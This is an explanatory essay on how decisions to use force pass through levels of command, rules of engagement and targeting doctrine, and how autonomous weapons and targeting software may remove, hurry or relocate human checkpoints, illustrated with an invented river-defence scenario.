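# Chains of accountability in decisions to use force, and how AI weapons shorten them

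## What a chain of accountability is

A chain of accountability is the sequence of people who authorise, specify and carry out a use of force, each answerable for part of the decision. The chain exists because a political decision to use force is too general to specify individual strikes. If a cabinet decides to defend an ally's territory, for example, someone must later decide whether destroying a particular bridge with a particular bomb at a particular hour falls within that decision. Checkpoints between the political decision and the strike allow people with authority to narrow, delay, question or stop the use of force.

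Weapons that choose their own targets change this arrangement, and so does software that proposes targets for people to approve. Depending on how a force uses them, fewer people may make decisions between the general order and the strike, or the same people may have less time to decide, or they may decide much earlier. Strikes approved through human chains also kill the wrong people, so a fair comparison has to consider how those chains work in practice.

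### Levels of command

Most major armed forces recognise three levels of command below the political leadership. Strategic command turns the political aim into military objectives. Operational command turns those objectives into concrete tasks, and tactical command directs the units and weapons that carry them out. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), builds on this division. It shows military decision-making as an iceberg, with the attack as the visible tip and the decisions that shaped it under the water, the political ones at the base.

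*El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the Spanish edition of a UNIDIR paper, lists 24 steps in order. The attack is the twenty-third, just before the assessment of its results.

| Level | What it produces | Steps in UNIDIR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Political | A decision to intervene, with political objectives | 2 |
| Strategic | Military objectives, categories of target, rules of engagement (orders on when and how forces may use force) | 4 |
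| Operational | A list of approved targets, with constraints on attacking them | 7 |
| Tactical | A planned mission, then search, attack and assessment | 11 |

An operational commander can decide against attacking a building and remove it from the target list before any pilot hears of it. Mistakes can also be made at this level. If an analyst works from an old map and lists a school as a barracks, the crew that receives the target has little reason to suspect the error.

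Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote for the diplomats who have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UNIDIR reports that most of the states involved agree that human control must mean more than being able to abort an attack at the last moment, but they have struggled to say what else it requires. One possible answer, illustrated by the iceberg, is that control is spread over many decisions and many people.

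As its makers acknowledge, the picture is simplified, borrows some terms from Western doctrine, and covers only targeting operations, whether staffs cleared the target well in advance or found it too late to do so. It leaves out self-defence and sudden contact between enemy forces, where a soldier may see an enemy and shoot within a second, guided by little besides training and standing orders. Comparing an AI weapon with all 24 steps therefore means comparing it with the human chain in its most complete form.

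### The rules each level must apply

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules apply directly to the choice of targets: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal controls on autonomous systems, traces them to articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A hypothetical air attack on a railway bridge shows how they differ.

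Distinction requires attackers to attack only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. If the enemy moves ammunition over the bridge, the bridge is a military objective, but the commuter station a few hundred metres along the same track is not.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose a signalman's family lives beside the bridge. Cutting the supply line just before an enemy offensive might justify the risk to them. Once the enemy has rerouted its trains, the attack would put the family at the same risk for almost no military advantage, so it would be unlawful.

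The third rule, precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. For the bridge, they might choose a smaller bomb and a time when no passenger trains run, and the crew would hold fire if one came into view. According to a background paper by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, precautions have been studied less than distinction or proportionality. This gap matters here because precautions include the duty to suspend or cancel an attack, which can be met only if someone or something is still able to stop it.

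All three military levels must apply these rules. Decisions at the political and strategic levels must also satisfy the law on whether a state may use force at all, chiefly the United Nations Charter's ban on force between states other than in self-defence. Each level checks different things because it has different facts. Strategic staff can ask whether railway bridges are a lawful category of target. Operational staff can check whether this bridge carries military traffic, and only the people watching it on the night can know about the train. UNIDIR attaches a legal note to nearly every step because a change that a crew notices while tracking a target may require a new assessment of whether the attack is lawful, however many people have already approved it.

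Article 82 of the same Protocol obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders at the appropriate level. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes guidance on building the law into the staff procedures that produce plans and orders.

Proportionality is the hardest of the rules to write down as a procedure, because it compares civilian losses with the advantage expected, and these are unlike things. Political authorities may set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from higher up. UNIDIR cautions against confusing this threshold with proportionality, since the threshold only determines who must approve the attack. A strike below it can still be unlawful. HCSS (2025), a Dutch policy institute, sees a related danger that targeting software may reduce the commander's assessment to a calculation and weaken the habit of judgement.

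### Two senses of accountability

The word "accountability" covers both having to justify a decision before acting on it and being open to inquiry or sanction afterwards. An armed force can meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

According to an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, the law of targeting assumes that whoever attacks a target can state the factual basis for believing it to be a military objective. The piece concludes that opaque algorithms destroy this basis. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a commander who cannot explain how a program found a missile launcher can still look at the photographs and say why the object in them is a missile launcher. The claim is much more convincing when the program's output is the only evidence, or when nobody has time to look at anything else.

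Governments have written this demand into policy as a duty of care. Under the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* suggests that the same phrase, in an international political declaration on military AI, calls for conscious decisions about a system in its particular context. On that reading, a commander has to know what the system does, be trained on it and know something about the target, so signing a general authorisation would not be enough.

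Accountability after the fact depends on evidence. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that AI systems can strengthen accountability, because an audit trail gives investigators the evidence they need to hold a commander to account. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* points out that accountability can also fail when an organisation blames the wrong person in the chain, or blames the right one and does far too little about it.

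Good records do not make up for a missing justification. A weapon might log every sensor reading that led to a strike, giving investigators a better record than any human crew could, even though no person had to justify the strike beforehand. A commander who learns of a strike only from the log also cannot prevent it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about cyber operations, notes that a system acting at machine speed may produce nothing that alerts a commander before the harm occurs. This is a problem for command responsibility, the doctrine that superiors answer for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

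In 2019, states in the Geneva expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) quotes both commitments and adds that how to carry them out remains a central issue of debate.

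### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. The most cited, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 edition of the directive kept the 2012 definition. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* quotes a similar definition from the Red Cross: a weapon that can "select and apply force to targets without human intervention".

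Both definitions depend on what the weapon does after someone activates it, and neither mentions AI. A ship's close-in gun, which detects incoming missiles by radar and fires on them automatically, can be an autonomous weapon under either. An AI weapon is an autonomous weapon whose selection of targets depends on machine learning or some other form of AI. Boulanin and colleagues write that the environment triggers all autonomous weapons. The person who activates one does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

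The scope of the US definition is disputed. The directive has a separate category, semi-autonomous weapons, for those meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The phrase "specific groups" is ambiguous, because an operator who tells a weapon to attack the vehicles in a convoy may have selected targets or only described where the weapon should look for them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what the term covers, and calls for an update. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further and argue that the definition should include the software that assigns targets to drones and other weapons, since the decision to strike may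 come to be made there. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive, so the 2023 wording may change.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who still approve the attack. As Khachatryan notes, such a system differs from an autonomous platform because nothing normally happens until a commander or operator approves. But the need for approval is weak evidence that the approval is well judged. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* argues that responsibility can be harder to apportion when a person and a machine reach a decision jointly than when a person decides to deploy a fully autonomous weapon.

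People often describe these arrangements by a person's place in relation to a loop, meaning the cycle of sensing, deciding and attacking:

- With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system attacks by default, and a person who is supervising it can override it.
- With the human *out of* the loop, the system attacks with no one in a position to intervene.

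The US definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes those with a human on the loop, so a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The Defense Department's directive does not ban such weapons, nor did it require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

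The loop is a useful shorthand, but it describes only a person's position. A supervisor on the loop has no practical control if the radio link fails or the weapon acts faster than anyone can intervene, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists both as conditions in which military systems may operate. A person in the loop can also lack practical control. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that once machines have taken over fusing data and analyzing intelligence, human presence in that part of the process is ineffective "for almost any purpose".

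### Removing, hurrying and relocating a checkpoint

Discussions of AI in war tend to conflate three changes that have different consequences. If an officer spends ten minutes comparing live video with intelligence reports before approving an attack, a force could remove that checkpoint by fielding a weapon that attacks without any such comparison. It could also keep the officer but allow only thirty seconds. Or it could relocate the judgement, so that engineers and planners decide before the mission which features detected by the weapon's sensors will mark something as a target. Compression means having fewer checkpoints or less time at each. Relocation is separate, though a force can do both at once.

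Time pressure in targeting predates AI. Armed forces have long distinguished deliberate targeting, in which staffs clear targets in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets found too late for that process and which UNIDIR describes as "compressed in time". Decision-support software adds to this pressure by design, since the ICRC reports that militaries want it partly to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it. Whether this harms judgement depends on which steps are shortened. If the software gathers the files in seconds and the officer still has ten minutes to read them, the checkpoint may be better than before.

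Relocation also predates autonomous weapons. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) observes that most modern weapons involve a gap in time and space between a decision and its impact. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a depot makes its judgement well before the missile arrives. But the crew has chosen that depot, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon has chosen a description of a target and a place to search. Boulanin and colleagues therefore describe a growing distance in "understanding" as well as in time and space. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* calls the resulting gap between authorisation and attack "temporal displacement" and warns that it lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did.

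How well planners can make a judgement in advance depends on the kind of fact it requires. They can decide months ahead that a certain model of tank is a military objective, and may decide it better than a tired officer at night, but they cannot know whether a passenger train will be on the bridge when the bomb falls. They can limit when and where the weapon operates so that the question seldom arises, and such limits are among the controls that Boulanin and colleagues propose. If they do not, and neither the weapon nor a supervisor can detect the train, the armed force has removed the checkpoint, even if it records the judgement as having been made at the planning stage.

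## Turning a political decision into orders

In a hypothetical case that later sections also use, a government agrees to help an ally repel an invasion. Enemy armoured units will reach a river by morning, and the ally's reinforcements need another six hours to get there and dig in. By evening, a brigade has orders to stop enemy armour in a 20-by-20-kilometre sector along the river for those six hours.

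| Step | Who decides | What they fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political mandate | The cabinet | Defend the ally's territory, with no attacks across the enemy's border | Where to fight, and with which forces |
| Military objective | Strategic command, with ministers | Hold the river until reinforcements arrive | Which units hold which stretch |
| Operation order | The operational commander | The brigade's sector and the six hours | How to stop the armour |
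| Rules of engagement | The government, with additions by each commander below it | Whom the brigade may attack, and how it must identify them | Whether a particular vehicle qualifies |
| No-strike and restricted lists | Targeting staff, under the operational commander | Named places to spare or to treat with special care | Everything that is not on the lists |
| Unit's task | The brigade commander | Each company's position and duties | When to fire, and at what |

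The mandate for many missions, especially peace operations, is a United Nations Security Council resolution. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US handbook for military lawyers, gives the resolutions on Haiti, Bosnia and Libya as examples. Those resolutions also set out how much force each mission could use.

Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) point out in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* that a mandate can narrow what the law allows but cannot widen it. Their handbook is an unclassified guide for any armed force, written by serving and retired officers from four countries. They suggest that political leaders may also explain their aims in plain language, so that commanders can respond when a situation develops. Political leaders generally decide whether their state treats a conflict as international or internal. That decision affects who counts as a lawful target, and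 nobody in the brigade can reopen it.

Commanders and their staffs then look for a way to achieve the political aim with the forces they have. *From Strategy to Orders* (Vestner, 2023) says that military plans often include several courses of action. In the example, the staff might compare holding the river with attacking the enemy's fuel depots further back. Their choice largely determines which civilians will be near the fighting, before anyone has proposed a target.

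The operation order assigns tasks to units, and rules of engagement regulate the force they may use to carry out those tasks. Cole and colleagues warn against using the rules to assign missions or give tactical instructions. Commanders can add a targeting directive, which may include a no-strike list of places that units must not attack, such as hospitals, and a restricted list of places they may attack only under special conditions. These lists go out of date. If the ally's doctors opened a field hospital last night, it may not be on the no-strike list, but the law still protects it.

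### Rules of engagement

Cole and colleagues list rules with blanks to fill in. For the river sector, the brigade's superiors could choose a rule that permits attacks on "declared hostile forces" within a named area, then enter the enemy's army and the sector's boundaries. They would also choose how soldiers must identify a target. One rule requires identification by sight, and another requires sight plus further means, such as thermal imaging or an electronic query that friendly forces can answer. So before anyone has seen a vehicle, the people who draft the rules decide how much evidence a soldier needs. If they choose badly, a careful soldier may follow the rule and still be wrong, since a warm engine on a thermal camera could belong to a tractor instead of a troop carrier.

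Declaring a force hostile changes what a soldier has to establish before attacking. Under the US standing rules, a unit acting in self-defence responds to an attack or to a threat of imminent force. Once the appropriate authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members without waiting for either, unless those members are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or sickness. *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a shift "from conduct to status". This makes correct identification more important for the brigade, because harmless behaviour no longer gives much protection to a vehicle misidentified as hostile.

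Countries also disagree about what a commander may do when no rule covers an action. The US rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for senior approval. The Sanremo handbook, by Cole and colleagues, takes the opposite approach: without a rule, a commander should assume that there is no authority beyond self-defence. For example, a US task force commander who wants to prevent artillery fire at targets that nobody is observing must add a restriction, while a force using the handbook needs a rule that permits such fire. Two allied brigades on the same river could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same gap in their rules. The handbook recommends that allies negotiate such differences away where they can and tell each other about those that remain.

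A US commander at any level who finds the rules unclear, too restrictive or unsuited to the mission may ask for additional ones. The operations staff and a legal adviser draft the request and explain why the unit needs the change. The request goes up the chain of command to whoever can grant it, and any headquarters along the way may turn it down. Legal advisers higher up sometimes reply that the rules already allow what the unit wants. *Rules of Engagement* advises particular care with requests that need approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, because senior staff will already have considered those measures carefully.

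A superior who does not want to refuse outright can retain a rule. In the Sanremo system, this means that the government authorises an action but a named commander controls its use. That commander can later release the rule for a single attack, or for a stated period, area or mission. For example, the brigade might be allowed to destroy the sector's road bridges only after the operational commander agrees.

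Commanders can tighten the rules they receive but cannot loosen them. In the US system, the regional commander takes the rules that the President or Secretary of Defense has approved, adds rules of their own and passes them all to a task force commander, who may add more. Restrictions can accumulate until a platoon is working under much tighter rules than ministers intended. US commanders must notify the Secretary when they restrict rules that the Secretary approved, which at least gives political leaders a chance to notice.

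Changes also have to reach the soldiers. *Rules of Engagement* warns that rules may be quite fluid in the first days of an operation, and tells military lawyers to go back through the message traffic for changes they may have missed. Soldiers often carry a card that summarises the rules. The chapter suggests printing new cards in a different colour and destroying the old ones when the rules change, or dating every card. But a soldier in a crisis has no time to read a card, so the chapter puts more weight on training, especially on exercises in which role players gradually become more threatening.

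### Who may approve an attack

Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a particular target, and it is assigned to a named level of command. Superiors usually keep more of this power as the expected harm to civilians or the political risk rises. In the river sector, a company commander might approve attacks expected to harm no civilians, and the brigade commander those expected to harm a few. The operational commander would decide on attacks expected to harm more. The cabinet's mandate ruled out attacks across the border, so any such attack would need the cabinet's approval.

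Higher authorities can also forbid attacks that the law would permit. Cole and colleagues list several such limits. A commander might prohibit any attack that would foreseeably cause collateral damage, or any attack likely to injure or kill more than a set number of people. A limit can also protect a particular group, such as children, or require units to disable a target rather than destroy it.

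An attack can be politically risky even if it endangers nobody. Destroying an empty border post, for example, might widen the war. *Rules of Engagement* notes that governments may restrict certain targets or weapons to limit escalation or influence world opinion. Governments also reserve some decisions for their most senior officials for similar reasons. For instance, only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise US forces to defend designated foreign forces or foreign nationals.

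A weakness of this arrangement is that the people who need approval often supply the harm estimate that determines who must give it. If the company commander wrongly believes that a farm is empty, the expected harm is zero and the company commander may approve the attack. The case then never goes to brigade, where someone might have caught the mistake.

US unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units, whatever limits apply to the mission. Some other states allow higher authorities to restrict that right. The line between self-defence and carrying out a mission is not always clear, so a unit that cannot get approval for an attack may be tempted to describe it as self-defence.

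### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews may have only seconds to act, which leaves no time to refer a decision upwards. Their commander instead sets a weapons control status in advance. Will Thibeau defines the three statuses in an opinion column for Blaze Media (2026):

| Status | An aircraft that the crew has identified as hostile | An aircraft that nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
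| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a specific order | Fire only in self-defence or on a specific order |
| Weapons tight | May fire | Must not fire |
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire |

Weapons tight and weapons free differ in what a crew may do about an unidentified aircraft. A commander who orders weapons tight accepts that an enemy bomber may get through because the crew did not identify it in time. Under weapons free, the commander accepts a greater risk that the crew will shoot down an airliner or a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder. Thibeau writes that commanders choose according to the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and may give different units different statuses. Near a working airport, weapons tight usually makes more sense.

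The crew must still make judgements. Even under weapons free, it must try to recognise friendly aircraft, and no status makes it lawful to attack an aircraft the crew knows is civilian. But the commander has already decided what the crew should do when it remains unsure, and is accountable for that choice. Thibeau wants to extend the same system to autonomous weapons, which raises the question of what such a weapon can identify.

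The statuses don't cover civilians near a target. That may be tolerable over open sea, but a ground commander who ordered "weapons tight" around a farm would be telling soldiers how sure they must be that a vehicle is hostile before firing on it, without telling them what to do about a family in the farmhouse.

### Mission command

A control status limits what subordinates may decide, while mission command gives them more to decide, within limits. The commander explains the purpose and the required result, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The approach goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army, where it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. NATO has adopted it as its overarching philosophy of command, but *Meaningful Human Command* cites research by Sjøgren and Nilsson, who found that Western armed forces apply it quite differently.

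Australian doctrine treats the commander's intent as indispensable. This short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state lets subordinates act when they have no further orders. The doctrine describes the style of the orders themselves as "what not how".

The purpose matters if, for example, enemy tanks turn away from the brigade and make for a ford just outside its river sector. A company commander who knows that the reinforcements need time to dig in will see that the tanks could still reach them, and will warn the neighbouring unit. One who knows only the task might think the job is done, since no armour remains in the sector. Knowing the purpose can also reduce the force used. If blocking a narrow road would hold up the tanks for six hours, the company may not need to attack them.

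Orders work only if subordinates understand their purpose. Australian doctrine makes the commander responsible for ensuring that everyone understands the problem. Commanders often check this by having subordinates explain the task and their plan in their own words before they leave, so that the commander can correct misunderstandings. Subordinates also need to ask questions. Cole and colleagues require commanders who find their rules of engagement unclear or insufficient to seek clarification immediately, because guessing could lead to an unlawful attack or a needless failure to act.

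Reports also have to travel back up the chain after a commander issues an intent. If the reinforcements are ready after four hours, there may be no more reason to stop the armour, and somebody must tell the companies, or they may keep pursuing an outdated purpose. If a company finds that the enemy is evacuating wounded soldiers along the road it planned to block, the brigade may need to change the plan. *Meaningful Human Command* lists monitoring the situation and progress as one of the four functions of mission command, alongside setting the intent, the roles and the constraints.

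Mission command also depends on trust, which Australian doctrine ties to competence in the task at hand. A commander might trust a company to defend a bridge but not to direct air strikes near a town. Delegating the decision does not end the commander's own accountability, which the doctrine treats as inherent in command.

### Central approval and delegation

Central approval makes it easier to treat similar cases alike. If each company commander decided how much civilian harm to accept, people in one village could face a greater risk than those in the next only because of which unit was stationed nearby. Senior headquarters also have more lawyers and analysts, and are more likely to know that a particular attack could upset negotiations. Their staff are not under fire, which may make restraint easier.

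Delegation is faster, and it leaves decisions with people who can see the ground. An armoured column moving at 30 kilometres an hour would cross the river sector in 40 minutes. If approval to attack it took an hour, it would come too late. Radio links may also fail. *Rules of Engagement* gives this as one reason for written rules, which convey national policy to commanders who may be unable to reach their superiors.

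Delaying or refusing a request for force can endanger soldiers, as a battle at Ganjgal in Afghanistan shows. Lieutenant Michael Johnson, a US Marine surrounded by enemy fire, radioed the enemy's coordinates and asked for artillery support, but commanders at an operations centre on base refused. In the law-journal article *Rules of Engagement*, Amore (2013) argues that the rules of engagement and a misapplication of the law of armed conflict contributed to the deaths of soldiers there. Amore draws on a television interview with Sergeant Meyer, whom the United States decorated for his actions in the battle.

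The case is a serious warning about approval from a distance, but it does not settle who should hold the authority. If the commanders misapplied the law, as Amore believes, the same headquarters might have decided differently with better training. The refusal would have been sound only if they had a reason for it, such as civilians close to the enemy's positions, and a survivor's account from under fire cannot establish what the commanders knew.

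Most armed forces mix the two approaches. *Meaningful Human Command* suggests that the growing volume of digital information is pushing them towards delegation, since a few people at the top cannot handle it all. Digital networks could also centralize decisions, because they let a general watch a company's drone video and decide in the company commander's place.

Retained rules keep the political judgement at a senior level without requiring a separate request for every attack. The operational commander could release a rule for the river sector alone, for six hours, and take it back afterwards. This works only as long as conditions in the sector stay roughly as the commander imagined them. If refugees start using the river road in the third hour, someone in the sector has to notice and have the authority to stop the attacks.

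### The order for the river sector

The brigade commander might give the companies an order like this one, which is also invented:

> 1. Stop enemy armour in the river sector from 06:00 to 12:00. The attached map shows the boundaries.
> 2. The purpose is to keep the enemy from crossing the river before allied reinforcements have dug in.
> 3. Inside the sector, you may attack the enemy's armed forces, which the government has declared hostile. Identify every target by sight and by one other means.
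> 4. Company commanders may approve attacks that they expect to harm no civilians. Refer all others to brigade.
> 5. Do not attack anything on the no-strike list. Ask brigade before attacking either road bridge.
> 6. Report every attack, and anything that affects the purpose of the operation.

This is a fairly good order. It includes a purpose, a time limit and a named authority, and a company commander could remember most of it. At eight o'clock, a drone's camera shows six tracked vehicles standing near a farm in the sector. Four are troop carriers, one is an armoured ambulance and one is the farmer's tractor, but nobody in the brigade knows that yet. The order leaves the company commander with these questions:

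- Does "armour" include troop carriers, or only tanks?
- Does "stop" mean destroy, or is it enough to block the road to the river?
- May the company attack vehicles that are standing still, or driving away from the river?
- Does drone video count as identification by sight? Cole and colleagues count binoculars and periscopes as visual means but list electro-optical sensors separately.
- How sure must the company be that a vehicle is not an ambulance?
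- Who checks whether anyone is in the farmhouse, and how recent must that check be?
- What should the company do if it needs brigade's approval and the radio is dead?
- Does the task continue after noon if the reinforcements are late?

The brigade staff could have answered some of these questions the evening before, by defining "armour" in a sentence and stating whether drone video was good enough. But each answer would have made the order longer and harder for a tired company commander to use. *Rules of Engagement* advises drafters to avoid heavily qualified language because soldiers must remember and apply the rules under stress.

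Nobody could have known the evening before that an ambulance would stop beside a tractor, or whether the farmer's family would still be at home. The company commander has to find out such things. With the purpose in mind, the commander might first ask whether six stationary vehicles threaten the river crossing at all.

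## Choosing and clearing a target

Armed forces choose many of their targets days or months before attacking them. Staffs study how an enemy force works, pick out the parts worth attacking, check the intelligence on each and ask a commander to approve the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest edition available to the public, describes how US forces do this. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for some action. A target is therefore only a candidate, and much of the work consists of finding reasons to keep or drop it.

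*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) examines this stage closely. Ekelhof attended targeting courses, wargames and exercises, and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers. The study includes an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If that is roughly right, the person who fires may have had little part in choosing the target, and a rule requiring a human to pull the trigger would not affect most of that choice.

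### The six phases

US doctrine divides the work into six phases. A joint force commander, who commands forces from more than one service, directs them all.

| Phase | What people do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent | The commander sets aims, priorities and criteria for identifying targets | Targeting guidance |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts and planners study, check and rank candidates | A draft list in order of priority |
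| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match targets with weapons or other means, and estimate the side effects | Options for each target |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves, changes or rejects the list, and planners assign units | An approved list and orders to units |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan in detail, confirm the target and act | An attack, or a decision to cancel it |
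| 6. Combat assessment | Staffs examine the damage, including damage to civilians | Reports, and advice on whether to attack again |

The phases overlap, and staffs often go back to an earlier one. For instance, the results of an attack may lead the commander to change the objectives, which starts the cycle again.

Much of the coordination takes place in a targeting board, usually chaired by a deputy commander, the head of operations or the commander of one of the services' forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff provide a sample agenda in which the board reviews the past 24 hours, hears the commander's guidance for the next 72 hours, goes through the plans for the coming day and ends with the list of targets. The Joint Chiefs want the board to keep a broad view and not become too involved in tactical decisions. The board is therefore unlikely to discover that an analyst has mislabelled a building,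 so someone who works on the individual file has to notice.

NATO also uses six phases, but they begin with a decision by its member states. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) explains that the North Atlantic Council approves broad sets of targets, such as the enemy's ground forces or its military supplies. A commander who wants to attack something outside the approved sets has to go back to the Council. Roorda's larger argument is that such a process could also keep weapons that select their own targets within the law.

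NATO allies do not agree on what a target is. NATO's definition includes any person or group on whom a force might use lethal or non-lethal means to create a physical or psychological effect. A village council that officers hope to win over could therefore count as a target, although no one is allowed to attack it. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, the United States objects that this definition is too broad for its purposes and keeps the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations.

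### Building the file

Target development starts with the enemy's systems. Analysts might break an air-defence network down into radars, missile sites, command posts and fuel supplies, then ask which of these the network most needs and which are easiest to damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several measures for this, including "depth", the time between disrupting a target and seeing an effect on the wider system.

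Depth would matter to the brigade in the invented river example. Suppose the enemy has a fuel depot behind the front, but its armoured vehicles already carry enough fuel for a day's fighting. Destroying the depot would not stop them from reaching the river in the next six hours. The depot may be a lawful and tempting target, but attacking it would risk lives without serving the brigade's purpose.

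An analysis like this can take months and may require unusual expertise. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery. An attack on the wrong part could start a large fire, endanger the people nearby and ruin a plant that the country will need after the war. Planners might do better to disable the refinery without explosives, but then they need experts in both refineries and non-lethal methods, and NATO has few of the latter.

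Analysts keep what they learn in an electronic target folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes US rules for documenting the choice of a target and citing sources in its folder. The folder should show, for example, why analysts believe a building holds insurgents' weapons and is not an ordinary shop. This record supports accountability before and after an attack.

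Staff first nominate a target for development, then place it on a candidate list once its file meets a set standard. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if commanders have limited what units may do to it. The air, land, maritime and special operations commanders then nominate targets from these two lists for a particular period, often a day. Their nominations form the draft priority list that goes to the joint force commander.

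There may be more targets than the force can attack in that period. Planners mark a cut-off on the draft list to show how far down they expect to get, but the force may still skip targets above the line or attack targets below it. The no-strike list is separate from the target lists because nothing on it is a target.

### Vetting and validation

In the second phase, a candidate must pass two checks before it becomes a target that units may attack. In vetting, intelligence analysts check whether its file is accurate about what the object is and what it does for the enemy. In validation, staff check whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it.

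In a US joint force, the intelligence directorate (J-2) manages the list of candidate targets and coordinates vetting with national agencies such as the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Popular Science, the manual on target development requires vetting before the agencies can approve a target. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional, and the commander requests it for targets that seem easy to mistake for something else or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would overload the agencies and leave them too little time for the difficult cases.

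That is a reasonable way to use scarce analysts, but the commander has to suspect a mistake before asking anyone to look for it. If everyone on the staff is confident that a building is a barracks, it will not seem to need vetting, even if the map they relied on is out of date.

The agencies' answers do not bind the commander either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that vetting is meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty of a strike, "not to reduce or share in the risk". An analyst can report that the evidence for a weapons store is weak, and the commander can attack it anyway. But the commander cannot reasonably claim afterwards that the agencies took over part of the responsibility.

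A board or similar body usually validates the target. The joint force commander is ultimately responsible for validation but may delegate the work. According to Ekelhof, staff ask whether the attack would be legal and serve the commander's aims, how politically or culturally sensitive the target is, how much collateral damage is likely, and what would happen if the target were left alone. They also check that the attack will not interfere with another operation or hit friendly forces. In NATO's process, according to Roorda, validation includes another check of whether the intelligence is accurate and credible. This repeats part of vetting and takes time, but it gives a second group of people a chance to find an error.

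A target can pass either check and fail the other. An enemy barracks across the border can be correctly identified but still off limits to the brigade because the cabinet has forbidden attacks there. It is more dangerous when a target is misidentified but passes the other check. If an analyst has labelled a farmer's shed as an ammunition store, the validation board will correctly find that ammunition stores are lawful targets and that destroying one would help the operation, but neither finding applies to the shed.

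### Six vehicles at the farm

The six tracked vehicles near the farm were not on any target list when the brigade received its orders, so under US doctrine they were unanticipated targets. Staff must apply the same general standards to such targets as to any other, but in much less time and usually in less detail.

The company commander cannot tell whether anyone is in the farmhouse, so cannot expect an attack to harm no civilians. The brigade's order therefore requires the commander to refer the decision to brigade. The vehicles are not moving, which gives the staff perhaps half an hour. An intelligence analyst opens a file of six candidates and starts looking for earlier pictures of the farm.

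A satellite photograph from a month before the invasion shows one of the six in the same yard, with a plough behind it. The analyst enlarges the drone's video and sees that the vehicle is a tractor, with a glass cab and no armour. The analyst takes it off the candidate list, tells the company and adds it to the no-strike list. The last step is easy to forget, but without it a different drone crew arriving an hour later may see a warm engine and tracks and nominate the tractor again.

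The analyst sees five armoured vehicles of a type the enemy uses to carry troops, and records five troop carriers. One of them is an ambulance with the same hull, and mud covers its red crosses. No older photograph shows it, because it came with the enemy.

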